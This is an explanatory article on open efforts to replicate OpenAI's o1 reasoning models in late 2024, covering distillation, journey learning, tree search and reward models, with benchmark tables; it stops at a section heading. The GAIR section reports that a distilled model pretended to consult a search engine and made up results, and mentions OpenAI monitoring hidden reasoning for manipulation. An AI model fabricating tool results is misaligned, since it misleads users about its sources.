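# Open attempts to replicate OpenAI's o1 reasoning, September to December 2024

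## What OpenAI disclosed about o1, and what others had to guess

OpenAI o1 is a series of large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Earlier chat models mostly started answering immediately, but an o1 model first writes out its working, which is often thousands of tokens long. OpenAI released a preview of the series on 12 September 2024 with large gains in mathematics and programming, but did not say how it had trained the models. Over the next three and a half months, university groups, open-source teams and Chinese companies tried to build an equivalent. They had little information beyond a few paragraphs of description, two graphs and eight sample transcripts.

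### The release

In September 2024, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users and some developers access to o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper model called o1-mini. The best-known scores it published that month were for the full o1, which the public could not use until 5 December.

Those figures come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the technical post that accompanied the release. Its main test was AIME 2024, that year's edition of an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. It had 30 problems, split evenly between two papers, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. The post also reports results on MATH, a much larger collection of competition problems. Most groups that tried to replicate o1 used a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. GPT-4o, in the table below, was OpenAI's general-purpose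 model at the time.

| Per cent correct | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, most common answer among 64 attempts | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH, one attempt per problem | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |

Quotations of these numbers often mix up the rows. OpenAI's (2024) product announcement gave 13% for GPT-4o and 83% for "the reasoning model", which match the 64-attempt scores. The running text of the technical post gives 12% for GPT-4o, which matches neither row. OpenAI also reported 93% for o1, which it reached by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and using a learned scoring function to choose among them. "o1's AIME score" can therefore refer to figures from 45% to 93%, depending on the model and the number of attempts, which matters when reading claims to have matched it.

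Both tests are now of little use for comparing models. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page lists a best score of 100% on a mock AIME, compared with 31% for o1-preview, and 98% on the hardest level of MATH, compared with 82% for o1-preview.

The two graphs drew as much attention as the scores. Both plot AIME accuracy against computation on a logarithmic scale, one for computation used in training and the other for computation used in answering, which researchers call test-time compute. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation already used. The training graph extended a familiar pattern to a new kind of training. The test-time graph was the surprising one, because it implied that a finished model could become more accurate by working longer on a question.

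OpenAI wrote that it had used a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. It published eight full examples of o1-preview's chain of thought, on tasks that included a cipher, a short program and a chemistry question. These were less tidy than the solutions of earlier models, and one algebra trace breaks off with "Wait, actually, this may not help us directly without specific terms."

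OpenAI did not disclose o1's training algorithm, the source of the reward or the problems used in training. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), updated on 5 December, described the data only as public material, proprietary material from partners and datasets built in-house. OpenAI also hid the deployed models' reasoning, and ChatGPT users saw only a model-written summary. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an evaluation of o1-preview, had access only to the number of hidden tokens, not their text. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant not training it to follow company policy, and that it did not want to show users unpoliced text. It also cited "competitive advantage". This reason mattered most to would-be replicators, since anyone who could read the full reasoning could train another model on it.

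### The vocabulary, on one problem

*Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides by Rush and Ritter from autumn 2024, uses an exercise that can illustrate all the terms needed here. Three baskets each hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas, and a fourth holds two fewer of each fruit. How many pieces of fruit are there in total?

A *chain of thought* is the working a model writes before its answer. Suppose a model has to count the pieces in four baskets, and the fourth has two fewer of each of three kinds. It might write 9 + 15 + 14 = 38 for a full basket, 3 × 38 = 114 for three of them, 7 + 13 + 12 = 32 for the fourth, and 114 + 32 = 146 in total. A *long reasoning trace* of the o1 kind also includes wrong turns. The model might first count 36 pieces in the fourth basket and reach 150, then notice that "two fewer of each" means six fewer and correct the total to 146.

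*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate written solutions to a set of problems by adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce the same text. If a stronger model wrote the solutions, this is called *distillation*. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts, say sixteen at the fruit problem, instead of being given solutions. Each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

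The reward can be based on the final answer or on the individual steps. An *outcome reward* is 1 for an answer of 146 and 0 for anything else. It needs only an answer key, but it gives 1 to a trace in which two errors cancel and 0 to a trace whose only error is in the last addition. A *process reward model* is a second model (or an extra function of the same one) that scores every step. Given the trace with 36 in the fourth basket, a good one might give the first three steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10 of being correct. A solution's score is usually the product of these probabilities, here about 0.10, and the low third value also shows where the mistake is.

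Step scores make *tree search* possible. From 114, the model writes several candidate next steps, in which the fourth basket holds 36, 32 or 30. The scorer ranks them, the search drops the poor ones, and the model continues from the rest. *Monte Carlo tree search* estimates a step's value by completing the solution from that step several times. If nine of ten completions from "the fourth basket holds 32" end in 146, and one of ten from "36" does, the steps get 0.9 and 0.1. The search then explores high-scoring steps more often, but also tries some it has hardly explored. A developer can run these searches while the model answers a question, or beforehand to generate solutions for training.

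A long trace in which the model abandons 36 for 32 looks much like a search that prunes a branch. But the model writes the trace as a single sequence of tokens, and no outside program chooses between branches. Much of the argument about o1 in autumn 2024 was over whether OpenAI had built a model that writes such traces or a system that runs a search.

### Three guesses

One guess was that o1 searches by writing several candidates for each step and using a process reward model to choose among them. Published work, some of it OpenAI's own, made this plausible. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a process reward model on the 800,000 labels. They then generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem with a model derived from GPT-4 and kept the one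 with the highest score. This solved 78.2% of the 500 MATH test problems they had set aside for evaluation, now known as MATH-500. They had used the other 4,500 test problems for training. The process reward model beat both a reward model trained on final answers and a simple majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study left open how to teach a model to reason.

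*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first circulated in August 2024, a month before o1's release. It compared two ways for a Google model to use extra computation on MATH problems: searching against a process reward model and revising its own earlier answers. Which worked better depended on the difficulty of the question. Choosing the method to suit the question equalled the usual approach, picking the best of many complete answers, with roughly a quarter of the computation. Extra computation could help more than using a model 14 times larger on questions the original model could already sometimes solve, but it helped little on the hardest ones.

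The o1 team's membership also suggested search. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* featured Lightman and Brown, the latter of whom had built search-based poker programs. Nathan Lambert, head of post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, worked out the search guess in the most detail in a September 2024 newsletter post, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. He supposed that o1 was both a generator and a process reward model, writing several versions of each step and rating them itself. He argued partly from the price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens, including hidden ones, for a model he thought no bigger than GPT-4o, so he reasoned that the extra computation must be going into discarded candidates. That is weak evidence, since a company can charge what its customers will pay. He also had to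 explain away an OpenAI representative's remark that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, by Zeng, Cheng and colleagues at Fudan University (2024), still treated search as the way to implement o1's thinking.

By then Lambert had changed his mind. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, published on 4 December, he argued for a simpler design in which o1 writes one long trace and learns to check and backtrack through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code with tests. The test-time graph was hard to reconcile with this design because it seems to require a way to control the amount of search. Lambert replied that OpenAI could have drawn the graph without such a control by sampling many answers to each question, sorting them into bins by length, and plotting the accuracy of each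 bin. As he noted, this requires many samples per question. Otherwise hard questions, which draw longer answers, would fill the long bins and distort the curve.

Lambert also had some direct evidence from his institute's Tülu 3, which was trained with rewards for correct final answers only. When the team kept training it past the useful point, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that". OpenAI's own comparisons were also consistent with his view. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks, which have no answer key. Lambert still expected OpenAI to have other models point out where failed attempts went wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published a few weeks later by the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a recipe without this feedback. It used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks,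 and long self-correcting traces still appeared.

The remaining guess was that a model can learn to correct itself by imitation, given suitable traces. Rush and Ritter called this "learning to correct", which means training on a failed chain of thought followed by a successful correction. *o1 a technical primer*, a December 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a variant proposed by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which interrupts a wrong solution at a random point, inserts words like "wait, that's wrong", adds a few more bad ideas and finishes with a correct one. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already put a version of the idea into practice by early October, in *O1 Replication Journey*.

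Rush and Ritter list two technical worries about imitation. The model may learn to skip over the planted mistake, and the mistakes it makes in use may not resemble the planted ones. The guess that o1 was trained this way also fit poorly with what OpenAI's staff had said. Brown said the team had wondered how to get the model to backtrack and correct itself, then found that it worked this out unaided. Another researcher recalled that reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought had done better than training on chains that people wrote. Imitation could still work for others, even if OpenAI did not use it.

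The guesses can be combined. Search during training can produce the traces that a model later imitates, and a model that began by imitating can go on to reinforcement learning. But the guesses implied very different budgets. An imitation experiment needs hundreds or thousands of good traces. A search system needs a reliable process reward model and enough hardware to run many candidates for every question. In reinforcement learning at scale, the model must write huge numbers of long attempts, and Lambert thought in September that only a few organisations could afford it.

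### What counts as a replication

The groups that announced a "replication" or "reproduction" of o1 meant at least three different things by those words.

*Replication of scores* means matching o1's results on tests such as AIME 2024 and MATH-500. It is the easiest sense of replication to check, provided the comparison states which o1 model it refers to and how many attempts each model had. Scores don't show how a developer obtained them, and distillation from o1 could in principle raise them.

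*Replication of behaviour* means building a model that writes long, self-correcting traces and gets more questions right as the traces get longer. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model can learn from a few examples to write "wait" and "alternatively" without becoming more accurate.

*Replication of method* means finding a training procedure that yields both the scores and the behaviour, and disclosing it in enough detail for others to repeat. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that such a procedure was OpenAI's own, so the practical test is whether it works. A company that releases a strong reasoning model but keeps its training procedure secret has not replicated o1 in this sense, even if anyone can download the model. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that they wanted to document the search for a method, including failures, and that matching o1's performance was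 not their primary goal.

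## Training on reasoning traces: GAIR's O1 Replication Journey

On 8 October 2024, less than four weeks after the release of o1-preview, the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published Part 1 of its *O1 Replication Journey*. Qin and colleagues started with the eight transcripts that OpenAI had released. They found that the mathematics transcript was 18,751 tokens long and that the cipher transcript contained "alternatively" 21 times. Two doctoral students in mathematics also mapped how o1 had solved one equation. The group concluded that an o1-like model needed training examples that, like the transcripts, included failed hypotheses, checks on intermediate results, and corrections.

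### Journey learning

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions usually shows a model only the correct steps from the problem to the answer. Qin and colleagues called this "shortcut learning". In their alternative, "journey learning", each example also includes mistakes, the point where the solver notices them, and how the solver recovers. The fruit trace that counts 36 pieces and then corrects itself would be a journey learning example.

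Few written solutions look like that, so the group had to make its own. It considered having people write out their full thinking and having two models debate, but it mainly built a tree of partial solutions and turned it into a single text.

The steps came from DeepSeekMath-7B, a small open-weight mathematics model that the group had fine-tuned to write solutions with each step on a numbered line. The model proposes several first steps, then several continuations of each, until the branches reach an answer or a depth limit. Without pruning, a tree with three continuations per step and a depth of ten has 3^10 = 59,049 steps in its last layer alone. If a reward model keeps only three steps per layer, each layer needs at most 3 × 3 = 9 new steps, and the whole tree at most 90.

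The group first used Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model, but found it unreliable on hard problems and switched to OpenAI's o1-mini, which judged each step right or wrong. On one set of labelled solutions, o1-mini had an F1 score of 0.86, against 0.73 for Math-Shepherd. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

A program then marks the steps that lead to the correct answer and walks through the tree depth-first, following each branch to its end before trying another. To avoid including too many failed branches, it takes at most one wrong branch from each step on the correct path, follows it to the end without further detours, and returns to the correct path. Each wrong step includes the reward model's explanation of the error. Models trained on the raw record of these walks did poorly, so GPT-4o rewrote the text to flow better while keeping the errors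 and corrections.

For the test, the group trained one version of DeepSeekMath-7B on Abel, a set of 120,000 worked solutions, and another on 6,998 solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of step-labelled answers. It then trained each version on 327 journey examples or, for comparison, on 327 shortcut solutions from the same trees. The final row adds preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers.

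| Per cent correct on 500 MATH problems | Abel version | PRM800K version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before either kind of example | 37.2 | 29.0 |
| After 327 shortcut examples | 38.6 | 34.8 |
| After 327 journey examples | 47.0 | 42.8 |
| After preference training as well | 47.2 | 44.0 |

Each of these scores has a standard error of about two points, so the eight-point gain over shortcut training, which appeared in both versions, is probably real. Its cause is less clear because the journey examples, besides including wrong turns, were longer than the shortcuts and contained GPT-4o's prose. Some of the gain could have come from imitating a stronger model's writing. The method used OpenAI's models both to judge steps and to smooth the text.

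The scores were also far below the 85.5% that OpenAI reported for o1-preview on MATH, although 327 examples would not be expected to close that gap for a 7B model. Qin and colleagues nonetheless described journey learning as the most crucial part of o1's technology that they had "successfully decoded". But elsewhere in the report they wrote that they lacked the evidence to verify their account of how o1's long reasoning works.

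One of GAIR's published answers is a fair example of what the model learned. The model corrects a real mistake, but one of its two checks only imitates checking. While solving for two unknown coefficients, it makes an arithmetic error and gets a = −3.5. It tests this value against one equation and wrongly accepts that −16 = −10 − 7. The next test ends in 6 = 7, and the model writes "Wait a second", goes back and finds the correct value, a = −3.

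### Copying o1

Part 2, published seven weeks later on 25 November with Zhen Huang as first author, used a much simpler method. Qin and colleagues gave o1 hard problems through OpenAI's API and trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the responses. They kept olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and dropped proofs and anything that needed a picture. They trained the model first on existing solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten at greater length, then on tens of thousands of o1-derived traces. Both stages used supervised fine-tuning, with no reasoning tree, reward model or other kind of training.

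The exact content of the traces the student model copied is uncertain. OpenAI hid o1's own reasoning, so the traces were presumably reasoning that o1 wrote out in its visible answers. The group mentioned "careful prompting" but did not give the prompts. It is also unclear which model was the teacher, because the text refers to o1 but the caption to the results refers to a "distilled O1-mini model".

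| | AIME 2024, problems solved | Average tokens | MATH-500, per cent | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 9,083 | 85.5 | 1,501 |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 9,903 | 90.0 | 944 |
| GAIR's distilled 72B model | 13 of 30 | 8,016 | 87.2 | 2,235 |

The paper's subtitle is "Surpassing O1-preview", but the lead on AIME was one problem. If each problem counts as an independent trial, the standard error of a score of 13 out of 30 is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, which is nearly three problems. The difference between two such scores is even more uncertain. OpenAI's figure for o1-preview, 44.6%, is slightly higher than 13 out of 30 (43.3%). The 1.7-point lead on MATH-500 is also within the margin of error. A fair description would have been "roughly level with o1-preview on two mathematics tests", which is still a striking result for so simple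 a method. The comparison also omits Qwen2.5-Math-72B's score before distillation, so it doesn't show how much the traces added.

The group also tested for side effects, which few replication attempts did, using a second model fine-tuned from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 mathematical examples in Chinese and English. On WildSafety, one of three sets of 200 safety questions, the share of safe responses fell from 92% to 86.5%. This is 11 more unsafe answers, which suggests a problem but doesn't establish one. The other two sets showed a small gain and no change. Accuracy on general factual questions in Chinese fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. The group attributed this drop to the longer reasoning, in which the model sometimes pretended to consult a search engine and made up the results. The model got slightly better at resisting questions with a misleading answer built in, from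 89.7% to 92.7%. Three experts also preferred its answers on open-ended planning questions.

### The Technical Transparency Index

By late November several other groups had announced o1-like models, often with little explanation. Qin and colleagues responded with a Technical Transparency Index, a checklist of 25 yes-or-no questions worth 100 points. The questions cover, for example, whether a developer has named its data sources, specified its search and reinforcement learning algorithms, defined its metrics and released its code. A model's performance does not affect the score. A developer that says it did not use a technique gets full marks for that item.

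The smaller attempts they graded were Open O1 and LLaMA-O1, both community projects on GitHub; k0-math, from the Chinese developer of the Kimi chatbot; and Skywork o1, from the Chinese company Kunlun.

| | Data (14) | Method (33) | Evaluation (24) | Open resources (29) | Total (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O1 Replication Journey, Part 2 | 10 | 33 | 24 | 12 | 79 |
| O1 Replication Journey, Part 1 | 10 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 76 |
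| Open O1 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 5 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| k0-math | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| LLaMA-O1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Skywork o1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is useful as a record of how little most developers had disclosed by that date. It is weaker as a ranking because the group designed the test, scored its own work and took the top two places. The group also calls Part 2's result "a perfect transparency score" in the text but lists it as 79 in the table. The full 33 points for method are hard to accept too, because one item under that heading requires the complete workflow behind the long traces, while the group writes in a footnote on the paper's first page that the distillation "will not be fully disclosed publicly", citing OpenAI's terms of use.

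### The argument against distillation

After showing that distillation worked, the group spent much of the paper warning against it, under the heading of a "bitter lesson". Its technical argument was that a student model cannot surpass the teacher it imitates, so a field that relies on distillation has to wait for someone else to build the next teacher. The group also warned that research culture would suffer. If copying o1 gives quick results, laboratories will invest less in computing infrastructure and search algorithms, and students will learn prompt engineering instead of working from first principles. Qin and colleagues also wrote that undisclosed distillation was already widespread, but they did not say who was doing it.

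The teacher's level is a plausible ceiling for a student trained only by imitation. GAIR's student model solved 13 problems, well short of o1-mini's 21. But a developer can also discard the teacher's wrong answers or continue training the student on its own successful attempts, and then the teacher's level is no longer a strict limit.

The cultural argument rests partly on a guess that o1's breakthrough probably lay in "inference time scaling and search optimization". If so, groups that distilled would miss the search expertise that mattered most. That guess has looked weaker since January 2025, when DeepSeek published a recipe that relied on reinforcement learning instead. The group's more basic point still holds, which is that distillation needs a model that already reasons and so leaves open how to train the first one. Distillation can replicate o1's scores, and perhaps its behaviour,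 without replicating its method.

### From search to imitation at Renmin University

A team at Renmin University of China tried search before turning to imitation. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, November 2024) describes the team's first system, STILL-1, which used a reward model to guide a tree search while answering. Built on an 8B LLaMA model, STILL-1 raised accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 48.2% to 70.8%. Most of that gain was possible without tree search. Extra training alone brought the model to 58.3%, and generating 100 complete solutions and using the reward model to pick one brought it to 69.0%.

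A month later the team changed course. *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave three reasons: the reward model, trained on mathematics, did not carry over to other subjects; the search was too slow for practical use; and the team had found no way to turn more training into a better model. The team now suspected o1 wrote its reasoning and its answer in one pass. Meanwhile, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had released DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-Preview, reasoning models whose full traces, unlike o1's, anyone could read. The Renmin team chose these two models as its teachers.

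The new system, STILL-2, is trained in three stages. First, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct learns to imitate traces from the two teachers on problems in mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. The model then explores by making up to 20 attempts at each hard problem, and the team keeps the attempts that reach the known answer. In the third stage, self-improvement, the team adds these attempts to the training set and trains the original Qwen model again. GPQA, in the table, is a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

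| Per cent correct | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 80.0 | 43.4 |
| Trained on 1,100 distilled examples | 33.3 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| Trained on 1,100 distilled and 1,800 self-generated examples | 40.0 | 89.8 | 56.1 |
| Trained on 3,900 distilled examples | 46.7 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview (teacher) | 52.5 | 91.6 | 58.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (teacher) | 50.0 | 90.6 | 65.2 |

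With 3,900 examples, the student came close to its teachers' performance in mathematics but did not exceed it. The self-generated examples seem to replace most of the additional distilled ones, but Min and colleagues drew them from a pool of correct attempts by many versions of the model, so some may have come from versions trained on more of the teachers' traces. The gains came mostly in the early rounds. If the model failed a problem 20 times, that problem never entered the training set, and few hard problems with known answers were available. The team considered reinforcement learning a promising next step but lacked the computing power for it.

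Training on the traces also improved performance outside mathematics. A version trained only on mathematical problems scored 53.0% on GPQA, almost ten points above the original model.

### Smaller data sets in 2025

Two studies from early 2025 reduced the number of examples further. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and selected 1,000 for difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 high-end Nvidia chips. The resulting model scored 93.0% on MATH-500 and 56.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 60.0% on AIME for the Gemini model.

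The paper's own automatic grading marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The wrong ones were kept deliberately, to teach the process of reasoning more than the answers. Selection seemed to matter, since training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7% on AIME. Training on the full 59,000 gave 53.3%, close to the selected set's result, but took more than 50 times the computation.

The s1 team also found a crude way to control how long the model reasons, called budget forcing. To shorten a trace, a program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning. To lengthen it, the program replaces that marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after the added "Wait" and gets three. Muennighoff and colleagues presented their plot of accuracy against reasoning length as the first open reproduction of OpenAI's test-time graph. Accuracy does rise with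 length, but much of the curve comes from cutting the reasoning short. Extending it past the model's natural stopping point raised AIME accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The curve flattened after six extensions, and too many could make the model loop.

The other study came from GAIR itself, which was using distillation again less than three months after warning about it. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 problems, with solutions from people, DeepSeek-R1 and other models. It scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500. The team had started with tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models, including R1, to find the hardest. On AIME 2025, which took place around the time of the study, the model scored 44.6%, according to the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

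The difference between 56.7% and 57.1% is too small to be meaningful. The Renmin, s1 and LIMO teams all measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME 2024 without fine-tuning, and got 13.3%, 26.7% and 16.5%. The gains from fine-tuning are much larger than that spread, but small differences between the fine-tuned models fall within it.

Both studies offered the same explanation for why so few examples are enough: the model's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, and the examples only teach it to use what it learned. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis. Ye and colleagues tested it by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500. They attributed the gap to the better mathematics and code in Qwen2.5's original training data. That probably explains a large part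 of the gap, but both were chat models, so any changes Alibaba made to the later tuning between the two generations may also have contributed.

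## Search guided by reward signals: Marco-o1, Hugging Face and the Fudan roadmap

Unlike distillation, search can start from an ordinary model, provided something can score its steps or solutions. The open attempts that used search differed most in where the scores came from. In October, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) released *OpenR*, an open software framework that combines process reward models, reinforcement learning and guided search. They reported that search with a process reward model improved results on MATH problems by about 10%.

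### Marco-o1: the model's confidence as the reward

On 21 November 2024, a team at Alibaba's international commerce division published Marco-o1, a 7B model. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether o1's approach could extend to open-ended problems, which have no standard answer and for which rewards are hard to define.

The Marco-o1 team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 60,266 examples. Of these, 45,125 were long reasoning traces from the community project Open O1, which the team had filtered. Another 10,000 were traces it generated with Monte Carlo tree search, and the remaining 5,141 were ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. Nobody outside Open O1 seems to know who or what wrote its traces. Zeng and colleagues suspected human experts or a strong language model, so Marco-o1 may also rely partly on distillation.

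The team then ran Monte Carlo tree search with the fine-tuned model. Instead of checking each completed solution against a known answer, the search scores it by the model's own token probabilities. If pᵢ is the log probability of the token the model chose at position i, and q₁ to q₅ are the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens there, the confidence in that token is

cᵢ = exp(pᵢ) / (exp(q₁) + exp(q₂) + … + exp(q₅))

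and the reward for a completion of n tokens is the average, v = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n. The exponential turns a log probability back into a probability. If the five likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 and the model picks the first, its confidence is 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.61.

This reward needs no answer key or second model, so it suits open-ended problems. But it measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Averaging also makes low confidence in a single token hard to detect. In a 200-token solution, a single wrong number with a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.9 lowers the reward by only 0.003.

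Zhao and colleagues tried searching with complete reasoning steps and with "mini-steps" of 64 or 32 tokens, which let the search branch in the middle of a reasoning step. They tested all three step sizes on the English and Chinese versions of MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school word problems translated into several languages.

| Per cent correct on MGSM | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 84.2 | 76.8 |
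| After fine-tuning, no search | 85.6 | 71.2 |
| Fine-tuned, search by full steps | 90.4 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned, search by 64-token mini-steps | 88.4 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuned, search by 32-token mini-steps | 87.6 | 82.4 |

Marco-o1's reported gains of 6.17 points in English and 5.60 in Chinese compare the original model with the best search setting for each language. Fine-tuning raised the English score by 1.4 points but lowered the Chinese score by 5.6, a drop the team attributed to training on English traces. Search then added up to 4.8 points in English and 11.2 in Chinese, so half of its Chinese gain only made up for that drop. Full steps produced the 6.17-point English gain but gained only 3.2 points over the original model in Chinese, while 32-token mini-steps produced the 5.60-point Chinese gain but gained only 3.4 in English.

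The scores for different step sizes differ by at most seven problems out of 250, too few to rank them. Zhao and colleagues also said they could not tell which was best, and wrote that the confidence reward gave the search results "significant randomness". They planned to replace it with trained reward models.

It is also unclear how much the confidence score helped, because the team did not compare the search with a majority vote over many solutions. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that a majority vote alone raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later Alibaba model of the same size, from 76.8% to 83.6%. Some or all of Marco-o1's gain could have come from more attempts.

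The team also tried adding a fixed sentence after the model's reasoning: "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes! I need to rethink from scratch." The model then solved about half of the difficult problems it had first got wrong. Zhao and colleagues did not say how many problems there were, and a second attempt without the sentence would have fixed some of them too.

Marco-o1's evidence on open-ended problems is three translations of Chinese shopping slang, shown beside Google Translate's versions. In the best known, Marco-o1 translates a phrase that literally compares wearing a shoe to stepping in excrement as "This shoe has a comfortable sole", which is what the phrase means. The translations are good, but the team chose the examples, gave no scores or ratings, and did not show what the original Qwen2 model would have written. MGSM doesn't test open-ended problems, because each of its problems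 has one correct number, so the question that motivated the project remained unanswered.

Anyone can download Marco-o1's weights, but the team released only part of the model's training data. On the model's page at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data sets, the developers acknowledged that its performance fell short of "a fully realized 'o1' model".

### Hugging Face: five ways to spend more computation

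Hugging Face also studied search, using a trained process reward model instead of the model's confidence. Its study, *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, aimed to reproduce the results of Snell and colleagues, who had used a closed Google model and released no code. Hugging Face released its own code on 16 December 2024, according to project notes on Ecosyste.ms. The study's three authors included Sasha Rush, who had also co-written the lecture slides on guesses about o1.

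Without changing the language models, the study compared ways to generate up to 256 solutions per problem and choose among them. *Majority voting* picks the most common final answer. *Best-of-N* picks the solution with the highest score from the reward model. *Weighted best-of-N* adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

Suppose four solutions give the answers 12, 15, 15 and 7, with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. Best-of-N picks 12, because 0.9 is the highest single score. The weighted version picks 15, whose total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Majority voting also picks 15, because it is the most common answer. If the two solutions ending in 15 had scored 0.3 and 0.4, majority voting would still pick 15, but the weighted version would pick 12, because 0.9 is higher than their total of 0.7.

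*Beam search* uses the reward model to score steps as the model generates them. With 16 beams (N) and a width of 4 (M), the model first generates 16 candidate steps. The program keeps the N/M = 4 with the highest scores, the model generates four continuations of each, and the process repeats. *Diverse Verifier Tree Search* (DVTS), Hugging Face's own variant, also keeps four steps per round, but splits the search into four subtrees and keeps the best step in each.

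The difference shows up when one branch scores well throughout. In this invented example, the 16 candidates continue four earlier steps, A to D.

| Earlier step | Scores of its four continuations | Beam search keeps | DVTS keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 | all four | 0.95 |
| B | 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | none | 0.85 |
| C | 0.80, 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 | none | 0.80 |
| D | 0.65, 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | none | 0.65 |

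From here on, every solution in the beam search begins with A. If A contains a mistake that the reward model didn't detect, the search can't return to B, C or D. DVTS still has all four, but uses three quarters of its computation on lower-scoring steps.

Hugging Face tested these methods on MATH-500 with Meta's Llama 3.2 models of 1B and 3B parameters, using five random seeds. Meta had reported 30.6% for the 1B model answering once. Majority voting improved on a single answer but levelled off at about 64 solutions. Weighted best-of-N consistently beat the plain version, yet even with 256 solutions it scored below Llama 3.1 8B. Beam search was much more efficient, needing 4 beams to match best-of-N with 16 solutions and 16 beams to match it with 256. With 32 beams the 1B model matched the 8B model, and its accuracy eventually reached nearly 55%.

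Beam search did best on medium and hard problems. On easy problems with large budgets, it fell behind best-of-N and sometimes behind majority voting. In the search trees, Hugging Face found that a single highly scored step could dominate the whole tree, as A does above. DVTS partly corrected this and did better at large budgets, but beam search remained better at small ones.

For its last result, Hugging Face used whichever method worked best at each difficulty level and compute budget. The 3B model then outperformed Llama 3.1 70B, which is 22 times larger. The result is somewhat flattering, because Hugging Face seems to have chosen the methods using the same problems it reported results on, and it graded difficulty by how often the model got each problem right. With a new question, a user wouldn't know the difficulty or the best method in advance. The Decoder also pointed out that the larger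 models had to answer without any search.

### How much depends on the reward model

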